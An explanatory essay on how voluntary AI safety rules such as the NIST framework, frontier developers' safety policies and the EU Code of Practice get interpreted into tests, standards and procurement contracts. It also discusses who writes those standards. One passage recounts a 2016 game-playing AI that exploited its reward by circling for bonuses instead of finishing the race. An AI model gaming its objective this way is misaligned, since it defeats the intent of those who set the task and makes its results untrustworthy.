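# The shortage of people who can turn AI safety rules into contracts and audits

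## What voluntary AI safety rules say and who has to interpret them

Voluntary AI safety rules are commitments and guidelines that no law requires a company or agency to adopt. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written them for developing, testing and using AI. They range from general advice on managing risk to promises about what a company will do if its model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon. Most use general wording, such as "appropriate testing" or "adequate safeguards", so others have to work out what those words require of a particular system.

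Voluntary AI safety rules are written in general terms because one document may have to serve both hospitals and banks, or stay useful as the technology changes. But before anyone can run an "appropriate" test, someone has to choose the test, the version of the system to run it on, and the score that counts as failure.

### Three kinds of voluntary rule

In the United States, the main general-purpose document is the voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and standards. NIST says more than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, and it released version 1.0 in January 2023.

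The core of the framework consists of four functions:

- **Govern** covers an organisation's policies, roles and lines of responsibility, and applies at every stage.
- **Map** is the work of establishing where and how the organisation will use a system, and what could go wrong there.
- **Measure** is the assessment and tracking of those risks.
- **Manage** is the choice of which risks to treat first, and the treatment itself.

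Each function in NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is divided into categories and subcategories. For example, under one subcategory of Measure, an organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results, but no test or pass mark is specified. The framework is meant to be "operationalized by organizations in varying degrees and capacities", so an agency with two data scientists and an agency with two hundred can both follow it while doing very different things. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST is now revising the text, but version 1.0 was still current in August 2026.

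A frontier safety framework is narrower. In it, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models) sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The common template dates from a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where companies promised to define when a risk becomes intolerable and to say what they would do then. *From Risk Framework to Public Claim* (Samadi, 2026) compares the frameworks that followed and notes that the Seoul commitments left open what each threshold means in practice. OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before it releases a model that reaches its "High" level in any of them, it must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining risk, and the company's leadership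 decides whether to accept it. Google DeepMind starts with early-warning tests and, when a model reaches what it calls a Critical Capability Level, adds a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed lists. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first framework matched each capability level with required safety measures, and Anthropic committed to pausing development if it could not put them in place in time. The current policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has been in force since 8 July and makes a recommendation to the whole industry for each danger. Each begins "A frontier developer should make a strong argument" and then gives the conclusion to be supported, such as that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic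 explains that specific lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid. It also concedes that companies may differ greatly in their ideas of good risk assessment, and that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. A separate column lists what it plans to do regardless of competitors.

According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act all build on these company documents. The AI Act places binding duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, with further duties where a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The third kind of voluntary rule, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, offers companies a way to show that they meet those duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and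 the safety chapter covers only the models with systemic risk. Signatories' first commitment under that chapter is to adopt "a state-of-the-art Safety and Security Framework", which is in substance a frontier safety framework.

No company has to sign the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that did and Meta as the most prominent that did not. Companies that don't sign still have duties under the Act, and they face more requests for information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and have to answer in more detail. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has had power under the Act to demand documents, to evaluate a model directly (with access to source code if it asks for it) and to require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission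 can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code is therefore less voluntary than the NIST framework. Someone at a signatory company still has to decide what "state-of-the-art" means for a given model this year, and the AI Office may disagree with that decision.

### From text to effect

Several people have to interpret a general requirement before it changes what anyone does. Suppose a city welfare office buys software that ranks benefit claims for fraud checks, and its managers have decided to follow the NIST framework. The general requirement is to evaluate bias and document the results. Someone must turn that into a specification with a measure, a threshold and the evidence that will show whether the software passes. The measure might be the share of honest claimants the software flags in each ethnic group. The threshold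 might be a maximum gap of two percentage points between groups, and the evidence might be last year's closed cases.

These are all choices, and another competent person might instead compare the share of all claimants flagged, honest or not, and reach the opposite conclusion about the same software.

The specification then becomes a clause that the vendor signs or a test that the office's own staff run. If the test measures the gap at 2.3 points in a small sample, someone has to judge whether that is a failure or noise. Based on that judgment, the office then withholds payment, orders a repair, limits the use of the software or carries on as before.

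| Step | Who usually does it | What the work takes |
|---|---|---|
| General requirement | Standards bodies, expert drafters, policy staff at AI companies | Policy drafting and a broad view of the systems that the rule will cover |
| Specification | Engineers or statisticians, with someone who knows the field of use | Machine learning, statistics, knowledge of (for example) welfare or medicine |
| Contract clause or test | Contract officers and lawyers for the clause; evaluators or a company's own testers for the test | Procurement and contract law; test design and software engineering |
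| Evidence | The developer or vendor, sometimes an outside evaluator | Machine learning, and the means to run the system |
| Judgement | An auditor, a regulator's engineer, an agency official or a company executive | Enough of each skill above to notice when a result misleads |
| Consequence | Whoever holds the contract, the legal power or the decision to release | Law and management |

Here, an interpreter is anyone who does this work, whatever their job title. Few people know all of the relevant law, machine learning, procurement rules and the field where the system is used, so the work falls to a team or to someone working partly outside their training.

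The welfare office and its vendor are separate parties to a contract, but a frontier developer can carry out nearly the whole sequence itself. At Anthropic, company specialists assess the risks and draft the Risk Report, a public account of the dangers of its models that it issues every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. The officer's listed duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application"; few frameworks give their interpreter a title. Outsiders come in later and have a limited role. Anthropic commits to a full external review when a report covers a model past its threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would need. It must also arrange an outside review of all or part of a report, in public or in private, whenever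 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it briefs on risk along with its board, asks for one. A separate review, roughly once a year, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewers check whether the company followed its process, not whether its arguments were strong.

### One threshold, several readings

That threshold for automated research shows that a rule can leave much to judgement even when it includes a number. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress undergoes "dramatic acceleration" for reasons that probably relate to the automation of research. The company defines dramatic acceleration as a doubled rate of progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, progress is ninefold, and a doubled rate means roughly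 81-fold progress in a year. The doubling is measured against the rate the company would expect, and the fastest extended rate it has seen, without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and it must seem likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

Anthropic needed several attempts to define this threshold. The February 2026 version described it as compressing two years of past progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean twice the progress or twice the productivity of each researcher. Anthropic chose the first meaning in April. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates with a simple model that doubling overall progress takes a four- to ninefold speed-up in researchers' labour, so the threshold would have been met much earlier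 under the productivity reading. In July the company changed the wording again to specify that the threshold is not met when AI merely offsets a slowdown from other causes, and remarked that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

People who knew the text well then disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's August Risk Report together with non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold" by then. Anthropic had reported acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private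 report's figures, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and without seeing the unredacted report, concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Days later Anthropic itself published two assessments, both of which Zinner quotes. In the document that accompanied its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. In a stock-market filing dated one day later, it determined that the threshold was met. Zinner points out that both can be true. The first assessment concerned a single model, while the second rested on what the company expected from future models, which the rule allows because Anthropic had written "observe or expect". All of these readers understood the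 arithmetic, but they had different evidence, weighed it differently, and were not all answering the same question.

### What interpretive capacity is

Interpretive capacity is the supply of people who can say what a general rule requires of a particular AI system and check whether the system or its developer has met it. A lawyer who can explain the AI Act but cannot tell a sound model evaluation from a weak one has only part of the skill, as does an engineer who can run the evaluation but does not know which clause it relates to. The term refers to a supply because one skilled official cannot handle all of a government's purchases.

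Whether a rule takes effect also depends on factors that are easily mistaken for a lack of skill, such as legal authority. Christoph explains that the AI Office could only engage informally with the companies it supervised until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them. This gave the office more authority without changing what its staff knew.

Equally skilled reviewers can also have very different access to the system. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only the company's internal report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. For its work on research acceleration, published two weeks later, METR had a similar internal report and extensive additional data.

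Independence depends on who can suppress or punish an unwelcome finding. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues and to redact any part of it, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers report that they changed none of their conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators share their highest-level conclusions on risk but redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative. An outside expert who reads the public version may be able to interpret the rule but unable to check the result. Anthropic's criteria for choosing reviewers list experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, incentives to be candid, and freedom from financial interest as separate requirements.

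Finally, a reliable method of measurement has to exist before anyone can apply it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of its research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". METR, which had far more data than most evaluators see, found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The people who can interpret a rule are often the ones who could devise a better test, so a shortage of skilled people is hard to separate from a lack of methods. But devising a test is research, and a larger staff may not do it any faster.

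Checking a developer's safety claims takes skill, access to the model and the authority to demand that access. Suppose a government engineer has spent years testing models for biological risk. She reads that a developer should make a strong argument, knows which experiments would support that argument, and writes the specification in a week. The developer then refuses to let her run the model, and no law requires it to agree, so her only evidence is the company's own summary. She can say precisely what the summary leaves out, but ten more engineers like her would be in the same position, because they would also lack access and the authority to demand it. An agency with access and authority but nobody with her skill would receive the model and not know which tests to run.

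According to the scarcity argument, voluntary AI safety rules change conduct only where people who can interpret the rules turn them into contract terms, tests and audit findings, and public bodies have too few of these people. On this view, the consultants and AI companies that do employ them come to decide what the rules mean in practice.

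## How general wording acquires a working meaning

General words leave some cases undecided, however carefully a drafter chooses them. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart illustrated this in 1958 with an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a public park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a dictionary doesn't settle whether a bicycle or a toy car is one. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled meaning and a "penumbra" of debatable cases, and he later called this feature of language open texture.

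Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied in the same year that even the core can mislead. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War army truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, yet most people would want to know what the ban is for before deciding whether it applies. So anyone who applies the rule needs to know its purpose as well as what "vehicle" means.

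"Adequate safeguards" has a far smaller core of clear cases than "vehicle". A dangerous model released with no safeguards plainly fails, but most models have some, so nearly every real decision falls in the penumbra.

### Precise rules and general standards

Drafters can leave fewer unclear cases by being more precise. Legal scholars distinguish rules in a narrow sense, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from general standards, such as "drive safely" (as opposed to the technical standards that engineers publish). *The governance misspecification problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, takes the example from the philosopher Frederick Schauer. Drivers can follow the speed limit and police can enforce it consistently, but it is overinclusive because it forbids some safe driving above 55, and underinclusive because it allows some dangerous driving below 55.

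In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow compared the work required by precise rules and general standards. A precise rule takes more work before anyone uses it, because its drafters have to study the problem and settle the details in advance. A general standard is easier to write, but everyone who applies it has to do some of that work again. Precision is therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often. Thousands of employers screen job applicants with similar software, so a precise rule for hiring tools could be worth writing. Only a few companies release frontier models, and each model differs from the last, so a number that makes sense in a rule today may be useless next year.

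The choice also affects how many interpreters a country needs. If 500 agencies each spend two working weeks deciding what an "appropriate" bias test is, they use about 20 years of skilled labour in total, compared with five years if five specialists spend a year writing one test for all of them. With general wording, each agency also needs someone who can make that decision.

### Ambiguous and misspecified rules

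A precise rule can still fail. *The governance misspecification problem* distinguishes ambiguous rules, which leave readers unsure which cases they cover, from misspecified ones. A misspecified rule relies on a proxy, an easily checked stand-in for what the rule-makers care about, that does not serve their purpose. The term "misspecification" comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would do so by completing the course. It scored more by driving in tight circles, repeatedly collecting the same bonuses and crashing into other boats.

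American copyright law had a similar problem. In 1992 Congress imposed royalties on equipment for making digital copies of music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common in homes. Its definition of a digital musical recording left out anything on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the appeals court held that the statute did not cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive. The judges acknowledged that their decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act". The text was clear to them, but the definition no longer fitted the machines people were using.

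A skilled interpreter can settle an ambiguity, as Anthropic did when it chose between two meanings of a doubled pace of research. If the rule itself is misspecified, the interpreter will apply it faithfully and still get a bad result, unless they also have authority to change the text. *The governance misspecification problem* discusses compute thresholds, under which a rule covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An engineer can check that figure exactly and still have no way to deal with a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. A shortage of engineers does not cause this kind of failure, so hiring more would not prevent it.

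### The four-fifths rule

In American employment law, a general requirement acquired a working meaning through agency guidelines. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids hiring practices that produce unjustified disparities by race, sex and other protected characteristics. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* (2026) points out that the statute does not define a disparity or a fair test. In 1978, four federal agencies issued guidelines on how to measure pass rates by group, what gap counts as a problem, and what sort of study shows that a test predicts job performance.

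The guidelines' threshold is the four-fifths rule. An employer works out the share of applicants it hires from each group and divides each share by the highest one. Federal agencies generally regard a result below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, the legal term for when a practice puts one group at a disadvantage. If an employer hires 60 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the threshold. The employer has not necessarily broken the law, because it can still defend its hiring method with evidence that the method predicts job performance.

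People with legal and statistical training did the difficult work once, and any personnel office could then apply the result with a pocket calculator. But a ratio takes no account of how many people it describes:

| Men hired | Women hired | Ratio | Four-fifths rule | How often chance alone would give a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 | Fail | Less than 2% of the time |
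| 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.67 | Fail | About 66% of the time |
| 6,000 of 10,000 | 5,700 of 10,000 | 0.95 | Pass | Less than 0.01% of the time |

The small employer has the worst ratio, but the evidence against it is the weakest. If it had picked ten of its twenty applicants at random, it would have hired unequal numbers of men and women about two times in three. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would have brought its ratio to 1.00. The largest employer passes easily, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance.

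Under the 1978 guidelines, agencies may disregard a large gap that rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and they may act on a small gap that is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The guidelines do not name one statistical test for every case, so someone still has to choose one. That choice may decide the outcome for the smallest and the largest employer in the table, where the ratio and the statistics lead to opposite conclusions.

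Applying the rule to a different kind of decision takes more judgement. Suppose the welfare office's fraud software flags 1 per cent of claimants in one group and 3 per cent in another. It leaves alone 99 and 97 per cent, a ratio of 0.98, which passes easily. Yet people in the second group are three times as likely to face a fraud check. The guidelines were written for jobs, where selection is the good outcome. New York City later put the same kind of ratio into its law on audits of hiring software, but an agency that wants to use it for fraud checks has to decide which group's rate goes on top of the fraction.

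### How a provider's documents can become the standard

The four agencies wrote with paper-and-pencil aptitude tests in mind. According to Just Security, neither Congress nor the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, one of the four, has produced an equivalent for hiring tools that use machine learning, so the companies that run these tools are working out for themselves what Title VII requires. Just Security describes the same pattern across AI regulation.

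People with a background in computer science ask how a system fails, what counts as an effective test and how to measure risk before release, while people with legal training ask who is responsible for harm, what process someone is owed before a decision affects them and how they can challenge it afterwards. Few people know both fields well, and laws have gaps where the two meet. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, meaning those used in sensitive areas such as hiring or public benefits. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. If nobody can effectively oversee the most accurate design, someone has to decide how far to relax each requirement, and the Act leaves that decision to technical standards. By contrast, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, covered testing for dangerous capabilities in detail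 but did not specify how the results should affect liability for harm.

Regulators and standards bodies publish the specifications missing from the rules late or not at all. The provider, the company that supplies the system, can't wait for them because it has to document that its product complies. It knows the system best and has the strongest incentive to produce a workable definition, so it decides for itself what error rate is acceptable and what counts as adequate human review, and writes this down.

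The last step comes when something goes wrong, such as software wrongly flagging people for fraud, and a court or regulator has to decide whether the error rate was acceptable. Because there is no published figure, the provider's document becomes central to the case. The first decisions refer to it, so a company's internal choice starts to define what the law requires.

The early steps have better support than the last one. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which died in 2025, left its key terms to later regulations, and critics complained that they could not assess a law whose rules did not exist yet. In the Netherlands, the tax administration used a risk-scoring algorithm on childcare benefit claims and wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. Just Security argues that a published limit on errors could have forced a correction earlier. For the last step, in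 which a court adopts an AI provider's documents as the measure of compliance, Just Security gives no example and says only that this tends to happen or may happen.

It also names two other causes. Standards bodies often have too little money for the task, and companies that help draft the standards have reasons to keep specifications loose. Training more people in both law and engineering would help underfunded standards bodies only if someone paid for those people's time, and it would not change the companies' incentives.

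### Legal endogeneity

Older research on Title VII provides better evidence for the last step. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law and how judges then assessed their responses. Her theory of legal endogeneity holds that a law's meaning comes partly from the organisations that have to obey it.

The process starts with a vague statute. To show that they comply, employers follow the advice of personnel managers and lawyers and set up visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies and internal grievance procedures. As more employers copy them, these structures come to look like what any law-abiding employer would have. Judges first mention the structures in their opinions, then treat them as relevant to whether an employer discriminated, and eventually infer from their mere presence that the employer did not discriminate, without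 asking whether the structures work. Edelman called this last stage deference.

Edelman, Uggen and Erlanger (1999), in *The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation*, traced the history of grievance procedures. The personnel profession promoted them as protection against lawsuits, employers adopted them, and courts later adjusted their ideas of fair treatment to include them. In two cases in 1998, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence for when a supervisor's harassment has not led to a dismissal, demotion or similar action. The employer has to show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the remedies it offered. In practice, an internal complaints procedure is usually central to that defence.

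*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Judges deferred to employers' structures more often over time. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on features of the organisation they could not observe directly.

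Both conditions are common in disputes about AI. A benefit claimant usually has less money and expertise than the software's vendor, and a judge cannot see how a model reached its score. Still, published opinions cover only disputes that reached a judge, and they don't show whether the employers who won had discriminated. Some of the grievance procedures may have worked well, in which case deferring to them did little harm. Unlike most grievance policies, AI documents can also include a measured error rate that an outsider with access to the system can check.

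### Why a company's reading might be acceptable, or might not last

A company is well placed to write the first draft because its engineers know how the system fails and which tests are feasible. An outsider may pick a threshold that no system can meet or that every system meets. The European Commission defended industry's part in writing technical standards on these grounds in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wrote that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise".

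The company's draft may not be final. Just Security concedes that a provider that writes its own standard risks having a court or regulator reject it. American courts have rejected readings they thought unreasonable. Taken literally, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers would make it a crime to use social media at work against an employer's policy. *The governance misspecification problem* describes how courts narrowed the law's key terms, though only after prosecutors had brought cases on the broad reading. Those judges did not need engineering knowledge to see that the literal reading would make millions of people criminals. Judges would find it harder to decide whether a gap of 2.3 percentage points in a fraud model is acceptable, and they are more likely to rely on whoever wrote the documents.

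Public bodies can also write the working meaning themselves. One commitment in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models concerns who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) works out what that commitment requires. It considers the ordinary meaning of the words, then the surrounding text and related law, then the commitment's purpose, and compares the result with good practice in other safety-critical industries. From this it derives priorities for companies and a detailed checklist for the measure that most needed clarifying. The Commission published the report on 28 October 2026, 15 months after the Code was published and almost three months after the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

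### Europe's late standards

The European Union had planned to have the details for high-risk systems ready before companies needed them. Since 1985 it has limited many of its product laws to essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the Commission cites one of these European technical standards in the EU's Official Journal, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law. Companies can choose another route, but they then have to show compliance without that presumption.

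The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, to write standards for the AI Act on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. After a public consultation, the national bodies vote on each draft. The Commission then decides whether the finished standard reflects the law well enough to cite.

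JTC 21 missed its August 2025 deadline. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, had already found that committee members struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. About a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements and with how the standards fitted together.

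Legislators then postponed the dates. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), most high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies more time but makes the people affected by these systems wait longer for protection.

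On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the first standard, EN 18286:2026, on quality management for high-risk systems (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Quality management concerns the procedures a company follows when it builds and maintains a product. A vendor of fraud software can therefore use the standard to organise its checks, but will have to look elsewhere for an acceptable error rate.

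An earlier dispute over the same subject shows how much can depend on the definition of risk. *Bias baked in*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, describes a push by large American technology companies to reuse the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. That standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the standard's definition, a company could have weighed harm to people against its own profit. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

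In this case public officials understood a technical document well enough to see that it conflicted with the law, and they had the authority to refuse it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the quality management work by more than a year. Some of the people it interviewed suspected, without offering evidence, that large companies wanted such delays because the companies preferred to keep the work at international level.

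### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the committee's members, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own, mostly from LinkedIn. It found 143 people who appeared to be involved. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society organisations.

The count is incomplete, and the group could not confirm every membership. The European Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200 in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, dated 8 January 2025. It also accepted that industry had the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

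A year later, the European Commission told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. It cited the results of a questionnaire that the committee's task group on inclusiveness had sent to members in March 2025. The membership may have changed since Corporate Europe Observatory's count, but the way consultants were classified could alone explain much of the difference. If all 24 consultants on the group's list had described themselves as independent, the corporate share would fall from 55 to 38 per cent. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check how consultants were classified. This matters because, as Corporate Europe Observatory notes, consultants on the committee do not have to declare publicly whose interests they are paid to represent.

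Headcount is a poor guide to influence. An official on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people really follow the work and at most five write the text. Another anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries who supported the same point turned out to have the same line manager. National delegations hold the votes, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that Microsoft employees regularly head the delegations of Germany, the United Kingdom and Ireland. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee has agreed, but can do a lot to shape that position beforehand.

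Four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and environmental interests also have some influence, with a legal right to take part but not to vote. The small-business organisation leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. The consumer organisation has experts in every working group. EU grants help to pay for this, averaging €1.37 million a year for the consumer organisation and €366,000 for the trade unions, but they have to cover all standards, not only those for AI. An expert from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents.

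### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was not ensuring an open and accountable process. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, release minutes and working documents, and make consultants disclose their clients. It pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice regards harmonised standards as part of EU law. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

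CEN and CENELEC replied in an annex to the European Commission's response. Under their rules, working documents should not be shared outside the participating bodies. They pointed to the public consultation on each finished draft, which is open to all interested parties through the national bodies. They also wrote that they had done more than usual to keep people informed about the AI standards, through a dedicated website, a LinkedIn group and an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

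The Commission argued that a draft has no legal effect until the Official Journal cites it, so the Court's ruling on public access to standards does not cover minutes and working papers. It said that releasing those would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission said this would exclude companies that supply AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a fair argument against banning experts who have conflicts of interest, but a much weaker argument against publishing the names of their employers.

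The Commission put more weight on its own checks. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. Its own staff will assess the finished standards. For earlier standards, it used assessors from the consultancy Ernst & Young, which has people on JTC 21 and works for companies in the industry.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman wrote to the Commission's president that important issues remained (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). She asked whether the Commission had legal means to require the standards bodies to be more open while they were still drafting. She noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest could also require access to minutes and lists of participants.

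The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026. According to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of each standard before approving it. She still made suggestions and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent. The decision supports the Commission's claim that a public official checks the finished text, but it doesn't tell outsiders who wrote it.

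Some participants want a different process for the most contested standards. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the law professor Karen Yeung and the consultant Patricia Shaw propose that CEN and CENELEC keep responsibility for standards that mainly concern compatibility or basic safety. Where people's interests conflict with the provider's, the Commission would issue what EU law calls common specifications after a more open process. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission wrote that it had no plans to do this for the AI Act but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. By October it had proposed a new law on standardisation in general. According to Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, the proposal includes new transparency and inclusiveness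 requirements and provisions on common specifications. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

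## Turning a framework into contract terms

A public body that buys AI can write its own specification into the purchase contract without waiting for a standards committee. A vendor that wants the sale has to accept the terms or negotiate them. Once the vendor signs, an otherwise voluntary rule becomes a promise that the buyer can enforce in court.

The contract binds only the two parties. Someone the software wrongly flags for fraud usually cannot sue over a broken term in a contract she never signed, so she depends on the buyer to notice the breach and act on it.

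### Two versions of one clause

Suppose the welfare office in the earlier example handles 50,000 benefit claims a year, 1,000 of them fraudulent and 49,000 honest. It is buying software that picks out claims for fraud checks, and it wants to hold the vendor to the NIST framework's request that organisations evaluate bias and document the results. A lawyer in a hurry might write:

> The Vendor shall supply the Software in accordance with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, including its provisions on evaluating and documenting bias.

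The vendor could run one test on its own data, find that the software flags honest people in one ethnic group three times as often as in another, and file the result. It would then have evaluated bias and documented the results. Because the framework sets no pass mark, the office would struggle to show a breach. Even if the office did show one, the sentence gives it no particular remedy.

An enforceable version is longer:

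> 1. The false-positive rate is the share of honest claims that the Software flags. A claim is honest if the Office closed it without finding fraud.
> 2. The false-positive rate shall not exceed 2 per cent overall. The rates for any two ethnic groups listed in Schedule A shall not differ by more than one percentage point.
> 3. The Office shall test the Software on all claims it closed in the previous 12 months. For a group with fewer than 5,000 honest claims, it shall use three years of claims.
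> 4. The Office shall run the test before it accepts the Software, every six months after that, and before any changed version goes into use.
> 5. The Vendor shall give the Office a working copy of the Software for testing, the score behind every decision and the results of its own bias tests. It may mark these confidential but may not withhold them.
> 6. The Vendor shall give 60 days' notice of any change to the model, its training data or the score at which the Software flags a claim. It shall keep the current version running until the Office has tested the new one.
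> 7. If the Software fails a test, the Office may suspend use and payment immediately. If the Vendor does not correct the failure within 30 days, the Office may end the contract and recover the fees it has paid since the last successful test.

NIST supplied only the idea of evaluating bias. The office had to decide for itself which measure and threshold to use, which population to test, how often to test, and what the contract would say about the right to evidence, notice of changes and remedy. The vendor's lawyers may contest any of these terms.

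### Measure and threshold

Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 2 per cent of claims are fraudulent. Software that never flagged anyone would be right 98 per cent of the time. Software that caught 800 of the 1,000 frauds and wrongly flagged 980 honest people would be far more useful, but it would be right only 97.6 per cent of the time. The false-positive rate instead measures how often the software harms honest claimants by wrongly flagging them.

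Even a 2 per cent limit would let the software flag 980 people who have done nothing wrong, assuming 49,000 honest claims and one claim per person. The table shows what other limits would allow if the software caught 800 frauds under each.

| Maximum false-positive rate | Honest people flagged | Honest people as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 490 | 38% |
| 2% | 980 | 55% |
| 5% | 2,450 | 75% |

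An engineer can produce this table but can't say which row is acceptable. If a flag leads to a letter asking for a payslip, the office may accept 980 unnecessary letters to catch 800 frauds. If the office instead stops payments while it investigates, 980 households go without money they are entitled to. Someone who knows what the office does with a flag has to set the number, and someone with authority has to defend it.

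The office also needs a limit on differences between groups, because an overall rate can hide them. Suppose 40,000 of the honest claims come from one ethnic group and 9,000 from another, and the software flags 600 people in the larger group and 380 in the smaller one. The total of 980 satisfies the 2 per cent limit, but the rates are 1.5 and 4.2 per cent, so people in the smaller group are almost three times as likely to face a check. A maximum gap of two percentage points would catch this case but would still allow rates of 1 and 3 per cent, so the clause sets the limit at one point.

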